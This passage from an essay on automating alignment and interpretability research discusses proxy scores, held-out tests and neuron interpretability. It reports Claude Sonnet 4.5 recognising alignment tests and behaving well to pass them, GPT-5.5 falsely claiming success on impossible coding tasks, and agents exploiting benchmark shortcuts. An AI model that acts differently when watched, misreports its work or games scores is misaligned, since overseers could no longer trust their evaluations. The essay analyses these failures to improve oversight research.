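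| Less concealed uncertainty | Does it answer confidently when it should admit that it doesn't know? |

The definition in each row is incomplete. A model can deceive without making a false statement, for example by mentioning only convenient facts, and training against the first row might not prevent this. People broke down the problem by choosing these definitions before the agents started. They also had to find or build several benchmarks for each failure and check that the benchmarks worked.

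Anthropic acknowledges that it picked the weak-to-strong problem because the problem suits automation unusually well, and that most alignment problems are less tidy. Both teams expect the bottleneck to shift to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark for it.

### Which interpretability questions can have a score?

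*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that automated interpretability is likely to make progress that matters for safety, but only on problems with well-specified objectives. The argument depends on whether a program can verify the progress. For the four kinds of question that interpretability researchers ask, a program can do so to very different degrees:

| Question | A possible score | What a high score could miss |
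|---|---|---|
| What does this component do? | How well a description predicts its activations on new inputs | Whether the component affects the output |
| Which feature represents this concept? | How selectively the feature responds and how well it steers | Other features that represent the same concept |
| What is wrong with this model? | The share of planted flaws that the agent finds | Flaws that arise naturally |
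| How do models hold beliefs? | How well a hypothesis predicts the effect of an intervention | Whether the behaviour tested is what anyone means by belief |

The strongest argument for writing such scores comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), the team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now starts with a goal that matters for safety, which it calls a North Star, and chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would convince the researcher that the goal was closer.

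Their leading example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model often recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations linked to this awareness, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. The North Star here is to stop models acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress the effect in one current model. The researchers did not need to fully explain how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

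An agent could search for such a direction much as the weak-to-strong agents searched for training methods. But it would need a more careful score than the rate of misbehaviour, because steering can damage a model and make it misbehave for unrelated reasons. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of the task. A better score would also require the model to stay coherent and behave as before on prompts it never mistook for tests.

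Proxy tasks can measure understanding as well as control. If a researcher is right that a single direction makes a model refuse requests, removing that direction should stop the refusals. Another of the team's examples is predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour. CHIVE turned essentially that task into a score, which showed that the interpretability tools added nothing measurable. A collection of case studies could not have given such a clear answer.

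The belief-tracking study by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues shows how even a broad question can lead to a prediction that a program can check. The prediction was that the patched model would answer "beer" rather than "tea". An agent could have run the patching and scored the results. The hard part was proposing an algorithm specific enough to make that prediction, and the researchers had no score to guide them in doing so.

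### When the score is wrong

When a proxy is poor, the mistake is in the score rather than the experiment, and an agent is unlikely to question the score. Nanda and colleagues give an example from their own work. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilds a model's activations for a given number of active features. The numbers improved, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what a better SAE would allow researchers to do. When the team tested SAEs on practical tasks, the results were often disappointing. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from SAE features to generalise better to new data, but they mostly did not.

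A research agent could have optimised the same measure around the clock. The SAEs' scores would have risen steadily, and the team might have taken longer to notice the problem. Nanda and colleagues also warn that a lie detector might catch only models that openly plan to lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases and still fail on a model that deceives strategically.

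Held-out tests are the usual safeguard against these errors, and the Anthropic studies show that they catch some of them. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents' improvements generalised when they optimised several benchmarks from different sources, but not when they optimised only one. However, held-out tests can miss shortcuts if they are too similar to the training task. In the weak-to-strong study, some shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on the harder questions that the researchers had set aside, because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

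A new dataset still would not have exposed Sonnet 4.5, because the model could pass any test it recognised as a test. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested. They could add that check because other researchers had already discovered the problem. Held-out tests protect against an agent that fits the score too closely, but they protect much less when the score and the held-out test miss the same problem.

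### When human judgement is the only check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research don't intend to deceive anyone.

The argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge: most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a test on today's model reveals about its successor. If people approve flawed work there, agents trained on that approval will learn to repeat the flaws.

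Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training for human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which could alert the model that it is being tested. And agents can produce far more work than anyone has time to read.

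Even if every individual paper is sound, combining them can go wrong. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a model is not scheming, and that each result is twice as likely if this is true. If the papers are independent, the ten results together are

$2^{10} = 1{,}024$

times as likely for a model that is not scheming. Someone who began with even odds would now put the chance of scheming at 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass them just as easily. The ratio of the two likelihoods becomes

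$\frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{scheming})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{not scheming})} = 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1{,}024} + 0.1 \approx 0.101$

and the chance of scheming is about 9%. A hundred more papers of the same kind would barely change it, because the ratio cannot fall below 0.1. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share assumptions, and if all ten papers read the model through the same SAE, they share its errors as well.

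In most sciences, researchers can correct such mistakes when later experiments fail and someone finds out why. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not be able to, because they might discover that a safety assessment was overconfident only when a misaligned AI is deployed.

The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments. People caught every example it gives of bad behaviour by current models, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting success on 29% of impossible coding tasks. Undetected errors are hard to count. The AI Scientist's accepted paper is some indirect evidence of them, since its reviewers missed the overlap between its training and test data, but looking at the code was enough to expose that flaw. It is less clear what would expose an error of judgement about whether the right experiment had been run.

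Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong methods could eventually help with this. If a method reliably gets good judgement out of a strong model with only weak supervision, people could use it to train agents on fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone has to be able to judge the fuzzy task to confirm that the training worked. They suggest practising on cases with a known answer, including research finished after a model's training data ends and tasks that experts can judge but novices can't. The shadow evaluations are close to the first suggestion, and the experts in them caught the agents' errors. But those experts had worked on the same questions for months, which will rarely be true of the people reviewing thousands of papers by agents.

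### The case for optimism

More of interpretability might become crisp if researchers could read a network's parts directly. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who co-wrote the 2023 study that used GPT-4 to explain neurons, raises this hope in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He argues that researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both contain.

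According to the essay, InceptionV1's last layer looked incoherent because of the model's architecture and the weak tools researchers used to study it. In newer architectures of the same size, trained on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata writes that researchers can now also understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

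Cammarata proposes studying neurons and circuits directly and running "experiments at agentic scale" to test explanations. Nobody would need to train an SAE or wait for something better before starting. Explaining each neuron is a small task whose result could be scored, so thousands of agents could work in parallel. If this went well, interpretability might keep up with new models instead of trailing years behind them.

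*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), puts some of this into practice. Agents write descriptions of neurons, which are scored on several tests. In one of these, simulation, a model uses the description to predict how the neuron will fire. Cammarata and others used the same basic test in 2023, and most of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly.

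Other researchers doubt that the essay supports so much optimism. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team that turned to proxy tasks, thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

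A measurement from late November gives the sceptics some support. The companion paper had shown that keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token raised one Qwen model's prediction loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An agent studying a larger model would therefore have many more active neurons to explain for each token.

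Proxy tasks can be used to test the claim without settling what "readable" means. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a Claude agent or a simple search to pick neurons from open models for safety tasks. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons therefore already seem useful, and they are easy for agents to try because they need no extra training.

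Explaining a whole behaviour is harder than describing its parts, because small errors add up. Suppose an explanation depends on 20 neurons and an agent describes each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 20 descriptions will be right in only

$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$

of cases. An agent that scores well on single neurons would still need to predict what happens when it changes all 20 together, and then make the change.
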